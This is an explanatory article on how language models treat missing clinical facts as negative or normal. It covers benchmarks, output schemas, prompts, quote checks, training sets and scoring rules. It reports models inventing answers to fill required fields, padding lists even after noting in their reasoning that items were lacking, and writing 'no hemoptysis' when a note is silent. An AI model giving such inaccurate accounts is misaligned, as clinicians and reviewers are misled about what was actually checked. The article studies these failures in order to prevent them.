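| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% / 53% | 98% / 60% | 90% / 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% / 60% | 95% / 68% | 96% / 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% / 64% | 74% / 75% | 93% / 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% / 41% | 93% / 45% | 89% / 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% / 52% | 74% / 65% | 98% / 90% |

Watanabe and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Once the prompt explained the range test, every model did much better on undeterminable cases, and most also did better on determinable ones. The losses were small, with accuracy on complete cases slipping to between 93% and 98% and three models dropping 2 to 8 points on determinable cases.

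The researchers also doubt that such a prompt is practical, because it takes expertise to write and is tied to particular scores. The objection about expertise is fair, since a patient typing a question into a chatbot won't include a lesson on score ranges. The objection about particular scores is weaker, because the examples all came from one score and the method still carried over to 16 others, although one of those, CHADS2, is closely related to the original. The models seem able to do the calculation but don't do it unprompted.

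### Letting code calculate the range

A developer can also take the calculation away from the model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present (with its value), absent or unknown. It quotes the words it relied on, and code rejects any claim whose quote isn't in the note.
2. Code converts the units and calculates which risk groups are still possible.
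3. If only one group is possible, the system reports it.
4. Otherwise the system asks the clinician about one missing input that could change the group, then recalculates.
5. If no available answer can settle the group, the system abstains.

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested this in September 2026 on 1,200 synthetic patients, 200 for each of six calculators. The calculators were HEART, PERC, scores for pneumonia, sepsis and lung clots, and a formula for kidney function. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and patients were sampled so that the notes left the risk group undetermined in exactly half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program that had each patient's complete data played the clinician.

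The study compared the range test with three other methods. The first asked about every missing input, and the second treated missing inputs as normal. The third was an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the note itself and could ask questions, run the calculator or answer at any point.

| | Ask about every gap | Range test | Opus 5.5 agent | Missing = normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct risk group | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
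| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Questions that couldn't change the group | 48.1% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Answered before the group was settled | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Risk group too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |

The range test halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing inputs as normal cut accuracy from 99.4% to 91.2% and put about one patient in twelve in a risk group that was too low.

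The agent's result is encouraging for current models. Opus 5.5 almost never answered too early, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong answer in 40% of the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench. However, the two tests are too different to compare directly. The agent had a list of the inputs, a calculator and someone to ask, which probably helped as much as using a newer model.

### When the clinician doesn't know

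Real clinicians can't always answer. In a harder version of the test, the simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave a quarter of the numerical answers only as a range. The range test's accuracy fell to 87.0% and the agent's to 83.5%. In 2.7% of cases, the agent also answered before the group was settled, which the range test never did.

Treating missing inputs as normal scored 88.0% in this version, slightly above the range test, because the scoring counts every abstention as an error. This method asks few questions, so it rarely gets the reply "I don't know" and seldom has to abstain. When the systems did give an answer, the range test was right about 97% of the time, compared with 89% to 91% for treating missing inputs as normal. That method still put 8.4% of patients in too low a group, compared with 0.3% for the range test.

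That second figure depends on what happens after an abstention. Vera Zúñiga assigned those patients to the highest risk group still possible. With the noisy clinician, this put roughly one patient in ten in too high a group. Some would have had tests or a hospital stay they didn't need, which is still a harm, though usually a smaller one than sending home somebody with a heart attack.

### Extraction errors in both directions

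The range test depends on the language model's labels. In about one in every 45 patients, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked an input as absent when the note didn't mention it. Code can't correct this because a false "absent" looks like any other stated negative, so the system won't ask about the input. Vera Zúñiga attributes most of Haiku's few wrong risk groups to this error.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs on a laptop, made the opposite mistake, labeling 17% of the stated negatives "unknown". The system then asked the clinician about any that could affect the decision. This led to 1.23 questions per patient, compared with 0.92 for Haiku, but Qwen's accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.8%.

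In a system that can ask questions, missing one stated negative in six added only about one extra question for every three patients, although the usual measures of extraction would make it look like a serious weakness. Under-closure does little harm when somebody is available to answer, but over-closure is dangerous because nobody learns that there was anything to ask.

All these systems probably scored higher than they would on real notes, because the test notes were cleaner and a Claude model wrote them for other Claude models to read. A small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that this added about 3 percentage points. On a messier set of notes, full of typos and abbreviations, the Opus agent was 99.8% accurate and the range test with Haiku was 98.6% accurate. The stronger model still reads difficult text better, and a developer could use one for the extraction step too.

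### Should a missing input count as normal?

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of medical calculation, also treats missing inputs as normal. It contains 1,047 questions about 55 calculators, and each question has a patient note and one correct answer. In one example, the task is to count how many PERC criteria a 61-year-old man met. GPT-4 found "no mention of hemoptysis" and assumed he had none. The researchers marked the answer wrong because the model had overlooked his lung clots, but in their comment they didn't object to its assumption about hemoptysis.

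There are good reasons for the convention. A calculator needs a value for every input, and a benchmark needs a gradable answer. A finding's omission is usually some evidence that it is absent, and asking about every gap would take time that an emergency department doesn't have. In Vera Zúñiga's test with a perfect clinician, the method answered 40% of cases too early, but roughly four in five of those early answers were still right.

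However, nearly all of the method's mistakes put patients in too low a risk group. In a score where abnormal findings add points, treating missing findings as normal produces S_min, the lowest total the patient could have, and reporting only that number leaves out S_max, the highest. These errors can't cancel out across a hospital's patients the way random errors might.

The damage also grows as more inputs are missing. Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with perfect extraction and different shares of missing inputs, this time weighting the cases by how often missing inputs would naturally leave the group undetermined.

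| Inputs missing | Cases with the group left open | Accuracy, missing = normal | Accuracy, range test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 61% | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 82% | 82.4% | 99.4% |

Assuming that missing inputs are negative or normal is a tolerable shortcut when a record is nearly complete, but it is least reliable for the records people most need help with. It also works better for rare findings such as hemoptysis than for inputs that are often abnormal. In the synthetic HEART patients, troponin was raised in 25% of cases and the ECG was abnormal in 40%, so assuming both were normal would often be wrong.

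### What real case reports contain

Vera Zúñiga also ran the extraction on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench to see how often the report alone is enough to determine the risk group. It was enough in only 52% of them, and the share varied widely between calculators.

| Calculator | Purpose | Reports that settled the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PERC | ruling out a lung clot | 90% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | kidney function | 88% |
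| CURB-65 | severity of pneumonia | 49% |
| Wells | likelihood of a lung clot | 19% |
| HEART | risk in chest pain | 13% |

PERC probably did well because a single "yes" is enough to fail the checklist. HEART needs several pieces of information that only a chest pain assessment would normally include. Doctors wrote these case reports for publication, so the shares could be quite different in ordinary hospital notes. The figures also depend on the extraction model. With Qwen instead of Haiku, the overall share was 47%.

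Vera Zúñiga also reports that treating missing inputs as normal gave the correct group for only 69% of these reports, and for 22% with HEART. These figures are weaker evidence against the convention than they seem, because the reference answers come from MedCalc-Bench, which already uses it. A program that extracted every fact correctly and filled the gaps the same way should have matched nearly all of those answers. Vera Zúñiga's extracted HEART inputs agreed with the benchmark's only 73% of the time, so many of the mismatches probably come from disagreements about what the reports contain. The synthetic patients are a better test because their full details are known.

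Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit that flagged 279 test labels (26.6%) as clinically problematic. In one example, the right answer would have been "not applicable" because the note lacked inputs the calculator requires. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the calculators themselves, including one in the HEART score.

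Krohn-Grimberghe also found that giving a model the calculator's rules raised its accuracy from 52% to 82%, and estimated that GPT-5.2 could reach about 95% to 97%. Such a score would show that a model can find values and apply a formula, but not that it notices missing inputs, since the benchmark's convention rewards filling them in. A model could even lose points for declining to calculate a HEART score without a troponin result.

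### Filling gaps in insurance reviews

Rules that don't use points have the same problem. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether models could decide if South Korea's national insurance would pay for a cancer drug. A patient has to meet every condition for the drug, so a patient who clearly fails one is ineligible, however many other facts are missing. If the patient fails none but some facts are missing, the case is undeterminable.

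For example, the insurance covers topotecan given on its own for recurrent cervical cancer, but only as a second line of treatment. If the file records a recurrence but not the line of treatment, a reviewer can't approve or reject the claim.

The researchers wrote 222 cases for 74 treatments and gave six models the official guidelines. The prompt defined all three answers, including "undeterminable". The models correctly identified 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones. GPT-5.4 identified only 45% of the undeterminable cases, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, identified only 70%.

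Of the 235 errors, 196 were definite answers to undeterminable cases, which Seo and colleagues call information gap-filling. The model answered "eligible" in 188 of them. Models tended to fill gaps with the value that raised no problem. In the medical scores, they assumed that a missing test was normal, and here they assumed that the patient met a condition when information about it was missing. A South Korean hospital that gives an expensive drug because of such an answer may have to pay for it after an audit.

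"Gap-filling" may be the wrong name for some of these errors. The models often overlooked conditions that the guidelines put in footnotes or subheadings. A model that overlooked a condition would not have detected that a fact was missing, so it had no gap to fill. For uterine cancer, where one treatment had 11 conditions, the models recognized only 17% of the undeterminable cases. Prompting them to check each condition in turn produced no significant improvement. The range test requires a full list of the inputs, and compiling that list from a complicated document is a separate task that models can get wrong.

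The study's rule is also stricter than a doctor's would be. Seo and colleagues point out that a doctor may reasonably assume that a patient with no record of earlier treatment hasn't had any. But an insurance reviewer has to treat the lack of a record as missing evidence.

### Questions without a formula

Most medical questions have no score, threshold or fixed list of inputs. In medicine, "premature closure" means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) looked for this in five models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

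In one of their tests, the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice exam questions. The models could abstain, but they chose one of the wrong options 53% to 82% of the time. Instructing them to abstain unless highly confident lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The questions still contained all the details about the patient, so this test measures the models' tendency to give an answer, not how they deal with missing facts.

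Another test, closer to the problem of missing inputs, used health conversations that physicians had already labeled, including 181 low-risk questions that lacked important context. The models answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for more information. They did much better on questions that lacked context but hinted at an emergency, where 5% to 36% of responses gave advice but failed to direct the patient to urgent care. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models respond to signs of danger more than to missing information.

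The low-risk figures probably overstate the harm. The basic prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The language model that graded the answers counted any direct answer to these questions as premature if it came without a request for clarification. The grader didn't have to consider whether the missing facts could have changed the advice. In one case, a patient asked about recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes, recommended seeing a doctor, and gave some interim advice. The recommendation passes an informal version of the range test if the patient should see a doctor whatever the cause. The interim advice might not pass, because it could depend on details the patient left out.

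## Prompts, output formats and training that teach the distinction

Developers can reduce a model's confusion between "no" and "not documented" by changing the output format, the prompt, or the model's training. The format should come first, because it is very easy to change and a bad one can make a good instruction ineffective.

### Repairing the format

Suppose a developer wants to know which patients have coughed up blood (hemoptysis) and writes this schema, a description of the output that the model must produce:

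```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "hemoptysis": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["hemoptysis"]
}
```

A Boolean field accepts only `true` or `false`. The example emergency note doesn't mention hemoptysis, so a model that follows the schema has to guess.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models guess in this situation. In the main test, 13 models received a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and had to report how people had reacted. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

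| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON without that option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

In prose, GPT-5.5 nearly always said that it had no replies to go on, but it invented a reaction every time the form had no place for that answer. Haiku and Opus have low figures in the last column mostly because they refused to fill in the form. A refusal is honest, but a program that expects JSON may crash on it.

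The type of field affects whether a model invents an answer. GPT-5.5 also filled in forms about support calls that nobody had transcribed. When it had to pick the customer's mood from a list, it invented one in all 20 cases. In the free-text field for a customer quote, it never invented one, and instead wrote that none was available. A yes/no field is a list with two options, so the model can't use it to report that information is missing.

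Some prompts tell the model what to guess when information is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models turn images into structured data, instructs them to fill a required field with the first value on the field's list if the image doesn't contain the information. That is harmless in a test of whether the output fits the schema, but a medical program with the same instruction would record whichever of "yes" or "no" the developer had listed first whenever a note didn't contain the answer.

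The repaired schema has a value for silence and a place for the supporting words:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "hemoptysis": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "quote": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
        "status": {
          "enum": ["yes", "no", "possible", "not_documented"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["quote", "status"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["hemoptysis"]
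}
```

For the example note, the correct status is "not_documented" and the quote is null. The fields are still required, because if the model could leave hemoptysis out, a missing field might mean either that the note didn't mention it or that the model skipped it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for structured extraction, also scores an explicit null differently from an omitted field.

The repair doesn't work for every model. In Usman's test, all nine open models rarely used the "insufficient evidence" option. Usman also ran five of them with software that blocks any output the schema forbids, so the option was always available. In about 200 trials, these models never used it in the three fields that described the reaction. They used it 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was, after inventing answers for the other fields. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured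 extraction*, Murin suggests adding a separate field that asks whether the note addresses the finding, but didn't test this.

Lists need the same care. A schema can require a minimum number of entries, which a short document may not be able to supply. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight open models on 558 real documents. When the documents had fewer items than the minimum, these were the shares of lists with too many entries:

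| Format | Lists with too many entries |
| --- | --- |
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

One model was told to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one, and it listed the sign-off as the third. A developer who asks for "at least three pertinent negatives" from a note with one denial invites the same padding, which would be negatives the note doesn't state.

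If the model looks facts up in a database, the format should also distinguish an empty result from a failed search. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business software agents, gives each piece of evidence one of four tags: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. The program may not turn an empty match or an error into "false" by default. An empty match can count as a "no" only if the developer has decided that the source covers the question.

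### Defining "no" in the instruction

People often say "no" when they mean "not that I know of", so the prompt has to define the word. An instruction for the repaired schema could be:

> Answer "no" only if the note contains words that deny the finding in this patient, and copy those words. Answer "possible" if the note mentions the finding but leaves it open. If the note doesn't address the finding, answer "not_documented". Never use "no" as a default, even if the patient seems well.

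The last sentence targets a mistake that Murin's automatic revision loop had to correct, in which the model inferred "no" from an uneventful hospital stay. A developer should also decide how to treat blanket phrases such as "all other systems negative", because otherwise two prompts with the same definition may produce different labels.

The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* has a similar rule, with three worked examples. A model may mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that can't be true if the claim is true. For example, if the claim gives 1850 as a founding date, evidence that gives 1920 refutes it, but evidence without a date does not.

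Deleting a bad rule from a prompt may not fix the behavior it caused. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested three versions of a prompt for checking clinical notes against the conversations they summarize. The original told the model not to flag omissions. Deleting that line didn't help, but explicitly telling the model to flag important omissions did. That task differs from telling a stated negative from missing information, but a developer who removes "assume no if not mentioned" from a prompt should probably replace it with the opposite rule.

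Worked examples can mislead a model if they all contain the finding. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to find diagnoses of substance use disorder in notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They chose the notes with the most diagnoses as examples. F1 was 0.865 without examples, 0.858 with one and 0.851 with two. These differences are small, but the researchers suspect the examples misled the model about what ordinary notes look like. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no examples, raised F1 to 0.900. A prompt for the repaired schema should therefore include at least one example in which the note is silent.

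A rigid output format can override instructions. Usman tested a prompt that forbade models to infer people's mood. It cut invented answers from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose. When they had to fill in required JSON fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, though each had only ten trials.

A cautious instruction can also make a model miss real information. Barali and Paudel took prompts that set a minimum number of items and added a line telling models to list whatever was available if the document had fewer. On average this removed the padding caused by the minimum, but models left out 24.3% of true items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no minimum. Min and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in CROWN-QA. Teaching a method seems to work better than asking for caution. In ClinDet-Bench, explaining the range test with worked examples improved most models in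 both directions.

Even experts need several attempts at such prompts. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months with seven cancer research teams that were using a language model to extract data from patient notes. Only 2 of the 14 tasks worked without significant revision. The clinicians knew how to judge the notes themselves but found it hard to put that judgment into a prompt. A developer should expect to test an instruction on labeled notes, including some that don't mention the item being extracted, and rewrite it.

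### Checking the quote

The repaired schema asks for the words behind each answer, so ordinary code can check whether those words exist. This Python rule sends an unsupported "no" to a person:

```python
if status == "no" and (not quote or quote not in note):
    status = "needs_review"
```

The test for a missing quote matters because Python finds an empty string in every text. Very short quotes are almost as uninformative, since the letters "no" also appear in "note" and "know". Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, rejected quotes of fewer than 10 characters, but this rule would also reject "no fever". Requiring the model to quote the whole sentence is safer.

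The code must search the same version of the note that the model read. Andrew learned this when a program seemed to find none of the right evidence in any test. A language model had reworded the notes after the reference quotes were taken from them, so none of the 1,000 quotes matched its note exactly. Changed line breaks or punctuation can cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

Mahbub and colleagues allowed for rewording by scoring how similar in meaning each extraction was to the closest passage in the note. This caught diagnoses the model had invented for nearly empty notes, such as one that read "consult completed". It removed only about 9,500 of the 622,551 extractions (1.5%), after lists of required and forbidden phrases had already removed 13%. Similarity scores are also risky for denials, because "denies hemoptysis" and "reports hemoptysis" differ by only one word and may score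 as close matches.

An exact match can still support a wrong answer. Suppose the doctor had added this sentence to the example note:

> Brother has the same cough, no hemoptysis.

A model could answer "no" for the patient and quote "no hemoptysis" from a statement about the patient's brother. The code would find those words in the text and accept the answer. It would also accept "Denies chest pain" as support for "no hemoptysis", because it doesn't compare the quote with the question.

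If the output included a field for whom the sentence is about, code could reject the brother's symptoms, but the model fills in that field too and can get it wrong. Mahbub and colleagues had a larger model review the cases where an error would matter most, which were diagnoses with no matching billing code. Its verdicts agreed well with an expert's, at 0.80 after correction for chance. For hemoptysis, a developer could use this review only when a "no" would complete the PERC checklist and send a patient home.

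Vera Zúñiga's system rejected quotes that weren't in the note, but its extraction model still falsely marked an input as absent for about one in 45 patients. In Barali and Paudel's test, about 47% of the surplus entries produced when the model was shown a minimum appeared in the document, so they would have passed a quote check.

After rejecting an answer, many programs send the error message back to the model and ask again, which can cause new errors. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were too short, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%. Asking again for a valid quote could likewise lead a model to supply one whether or not it fits. The retry message should repeat that "not_documented" is an acceptable answer.

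The quote check can't catch denials that the model overlooks, because a "not_documented" label has no quote to check. Code can search the notes with that label for related words, such as "blood" or "bloody", and send any matches to a person. The search won't find every unusual wording, but it would catch a missed "no coughing blood".

### Building a matched training set

Some hospitals run small models on their own computers to protect patients' privacy. If such a model ignores both the option and the instruction, the developer may have to train it. A useful training set contains several versions of one note that differ only in what the doctor wrote about a finding. These are versions of the example note for chest pain:

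| Version | Sentence in the note | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmed | "Reports chest pain." | yes |
| Denied | "Denies chest pain." | no |
| Hedged | "May have had chest pain, history unclear." | possible |
| Deleted | none | not_documented |
| About a relative | "Brother had chest pain." | not_documented |

The man's age, fever and X-ray are the same in every version, so the model can't use them to guess the label. If denials appeared only in notes about healthy patients, the model could learn to answer "no" whenever a patient seemed well. The set should cover many notes, findings and wordings, or the model may learn only that "denies" means "no".

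A model can't learn to recognize missing information from collections that label only mentions. In the 2010 competition's data, deleting "chest pain" from a note would also delete its label, so a model trained on those examples never sees a note that leaves out the finding in question. A developer could label every unmarked finding "not documented", but some of those labels would be wrong because annotators overlook findings, as the physician in the ConText test did. Most of the examples would also be too easy, because a model learns little from being told that a note about a cough doesn't mention a broken ankle.

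The training method can also affect the balance between missed items and false extractions. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on correct extractions from dental notes, after which the models found more of the real items but also extracted too much. A second stage, which trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the false extractions and kept most of the gain. The matched set supplies such pairs, although the dental study did not test this use. The better answer is "not_documented" for the deleted version and "no" for the denied version.

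### Making sure the deletion leaves no clue

Deleting one sentence may not remove all the information about chest pain from the note. If the plan at the end still reads "pain-free, discharge", "not_documented" is the wrong label. The edit can also leave a trace, such as an empty heading or a placeholder, and a model may learn to detect that trace instead of the missing information.

Andrew's study shows that such training can go badly wrong. The task used 1,000 synthetic notes and was to decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of a treatment. Andrew trained a version of BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for clinical text, to decline if a note lacked the information. The training examples of missing information either included a sentence saying that it was missing or had a marker in place of a time word.

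The model learned to recognize the announcement rather than the missing information. It answered 99% of the intact notes and declined 99% of the marked ones. But when Andrew added the announcement to 89 intact notes and changed nothing else, the number it answered fell from 89 to 3. When Andrew deleted the information from 81 notes without adding the announcement, the model answered all 81, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 59%.

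To build the unannounced deletions, Andrew used a procedure that would also suit a set about findings:

1. A language model edits the note to remove the information, without leaving a notice, bracket or gap.
2. A text search looks for leftover cues. In Andrew's notes these were dates and words such as "before". For chest pain they would be words such as "pain", "angina" and "cardiac".
3. A language model that sees only the edited note tries to recover the answer.
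4. Starting from the same set of original notes, the editor also makes lightly reworded versions that keep the information. If the trained model declines these too, it is reacting to the editing.

The third step is worth the effort because 269 of the 507 deletions Andrew accepted had passed the text search but still let the judging model infer an order from the remaining wording. Andrew kept these in a separate group.

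For findings, the judging model should quote any words that address chest pain, not guess whether the patient had it. An ECG order might suggest chest pain, but it doesn't report the symptom. Including the order is harmless in a matched set because it appears in every version, and it is a good test of whether the model guesses.

A developer should also check how well a few crude rules predict the labels. Andrew found that a rule using only the order of the two events and the number of days mentioned got 65% of the original notes right, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer. If note length alone predicts "not_documented", the model can learn to rely on length instead of what the note says.

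### Putting a price on each error

Training and testing both depend on how the grader scores mistakes. Suppose a false "no" for a silent note costs a, and answering "not documented" when the note contains a denial costs b. Let p be the model's probability that the note contains a denial, and suppose that silence is the only other possibility. The expected costs are then:

- answering "no": a(1 − p)
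- answering "not documented": bp

"No" is the better answer when a(1 − p) < bp, which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b).

If a false "no" is nine times as bad as a missed "no", then a = 9, b = 1 and the threshold is 9/10.

| Probability of a denial | Expected cost of "no" | Expected cost of "not documented" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

At 80%, the model should still answer "not documented", even though a denial is more likely. The right ratio depends partly on whether a doctor can ask the patient again, because a missed denial does little harm if they can.

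Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to general knowledge questions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that training models to do well on such tests helps keep false answers common.

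Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, which matches a = 9 and b = 1 above. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

The argument changes slightly for reading documents, because "not documented" is the correct answer whenever the note doesn't mention the item, whereas "I don't know" is never the correct answer to a factual question. A grader that scores the labels separately therefore rewards "not documented", and under simple accuracy the threshold for choosing it is a probability of one half. A grader that merges "no" with "not documented" removes the incentive to choose correctly between them, as this table of penalties shows.

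| Note | Model's answer | Labels scored separately | Labels merged | a = 9, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a denial | "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a denial | "not documented" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is silent | "no" | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Is silent | "not documented" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader merges "no" and "not mentioned" into one label, either answer is marked correct whether the note rules something out or doesn't mention it, so a model gains nothing by telling the two cases apart. Grading is even worse if the grader accepts only "no" for notes that don't mention it, because the model then loses points for correctly answering "not mentioned".

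Weighted penalties can mislead too. On the invented form with 900 silent fields and 30 denials, a program that always answers "not documented" has a total penalty of 30. A program that finds every denial but gives four false "no" answers has a total penalty of 36, so it looks worse unless the developer also reports the separate error rates. The threshold also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, which a developer must check on labeled notes.

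### Training models to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. The researchers rewarded correct answers and gave an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Too large a reward would teach a model to give up on questions it could answer.

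Bad training data can have the same effect. An earlier version of Andrew's model declined to answer for 144 of 150 notes that contained the information, probably because the mismatched quotes had produced training labels that marked no words as evidence. The six answers it did give were all correct, so a developer who looked only at the accuracy of its answers would have seen 100% and thought the model was excellent.

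Andrew also tested Mistral Small 3.2, a larger model, without special training. Among notes from which the judging model could not recover the answer, Mistral answered 76% before the deletion and 28% after it. Light rewording barely changed the share it answered, so the model did react to the missing information. This result makes Mistral look somewhat better than it should because the same model had served as the judge. Mistral also declined to answer on 30% of the intact notes.

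Training a model to reason doesn't reliably help. Barali and Paudel cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 study in which such training reduced abstention by 24% on average. In their own test, turning on Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mode increased the share of lists with too many entries from about 45% to 82%. In nearly nine in ten of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document had too few items but still padded the list.

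Good behavior on one task may not carry over to another. In Usman's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields but refused in all 20 trials about a customer's untranscribed call. Usman attributes such differences to training because model size doesn't explain them, but had no access to the companies' training methods.

None of these experiments distinguishes stated negatives from missing information. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* trains models to admit when they don't know an answer, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares ways of doing this for short factual questions with no document to read. Andrew's notes lack information about the order of events, but no version of a note contains a denial. A model could learn from any of these experiments to abstain more often and still answer "not documented" after reading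 "denies chest pain".

The closest precedent is Karargyris and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, which improved a model's recognition of denied findings by giving less weight to reports that didn't mention the finding. An equivalent test for text would be to train a language model on matched notes, then measure on new notes how often it wrongly answers "no" when the sentence about a finding is deleted, and how often it wrongly answers "not documented" when that sentence is a denial.

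## Reporting absence honestly

A model can label every finding correctly and still write a misleading summary. For example, it might label hemoptysis (coughing up blood) as "not_documented" but write "no hemoptysis" in the summary. A doctor who reads only the summary would then think the record rules out hemoptysis, when it doesn't mention it.

### Why an unchecked "no" misleads

The argument against writing that sentence has three premises:

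1. Someone who reads "there is no X" in a report takes it to mean that somebody checked for X.
2. If nobody checked, the reader now has a false belief about the evidence, even if X is in fact absent.
3. An honest writer doesn't give readers false beliefs about the evidence when it is easy to avoid.

It follows that an honest report has to make clear whether anybody checked.

The first premise is about how people read. A doctor who sees "no hemoptysis" will normally assume that a colleague asked.

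A "no hemoptysis" based on the example note can do harm even if it is true, though people may resist this second premise because a true statement seems harmless. The note would be the same whether or not the man had coughed up blood, so the statement could be right only by luck. The next doctor has no way to know that, so they will think somebody has settled the question and won't ask it.

The third premise requires more than not lying. A writer who sincerely believes that the patient is fine can still violate it by implying that someone checked when no one did. The argument therefore applies to a language model whether or not the model has intentions. The word "easy" matters, though, because a model that has just read a short note can add "not mentioned" with almost no effort, while a doctor recalling a patient from last year has a better excuse for leaving it out.

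### Two objections

Readers often know how to interpret silence. On a ward that charts by exception, a blank means that a nurse checked and found nothing unusual, so writing out every negative would waste time. This is consistent with the argument, which requires only that readers can tell whether somebody checked, and a shared convention can be enough for that. The convention stops working when a model summarizes the chart for a doctor at another hospital who doesn't know the ward's rules, or when the nurse skipped the checks.

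*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* acknowledges that a concise clinical note can legitimately omit facts that came up in the conversation. That doesn't justify writing "denies hemoptysis" when nobody asked about it. The phrase "all other systems negative" comes close to being a convention that allows such additions, since many doctors write it without asking about every system. Readers who know this learn little from the phrase, and it misleads readers who don't.

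The writer of an honest report can cover all the gaps in one sentence, such as "I read only the emergency note, and it doesn't mention anything not listed here," and then name the few that could change a decision. This answers the other objection, that an honest report would be full of "unknown" and nobody would use it. No doctor wants to read a full list of unknowns. On the 134-item forms that Kaczmarek and colleagues studied, "unknown" was the right answer for about 129 items per patient.

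Part of the objection still holds. Caveats take time to read, and a busy doctor may skip them. Someone may also have to go back to the patient with a question. An unsupported "no" saves that time only because the doctor can't tell there was a question to ask.

### Four sentences that are easy to confuse

A writer who wants to report that something is absent can choose between four sentences, which need different evidence.

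| Sentence | Example | What the writer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is absent. | "He has not coughed up blood." | good evidence about the man himself |
| According to the source, X is absent. | "According to the emergency note, he denies coughing up blood." | words in the note that deny it |
| I searched these sources and found no X. | "I read the whole emergency note and found no mention of coughing up blood." | a full search of the named source |
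| I did not check. | "I did not check whether he has coughed up blood." | nothing |

If a record wrongly says that X is absent, "According to the source, X is absent" is true but "X is absent" is false. A writer who drops "according to the source" is therefore vouching for the source. To go from "I found no X" to "X is absent", the writer instead needs a source complete enough that it would have mentioned X if X were present.

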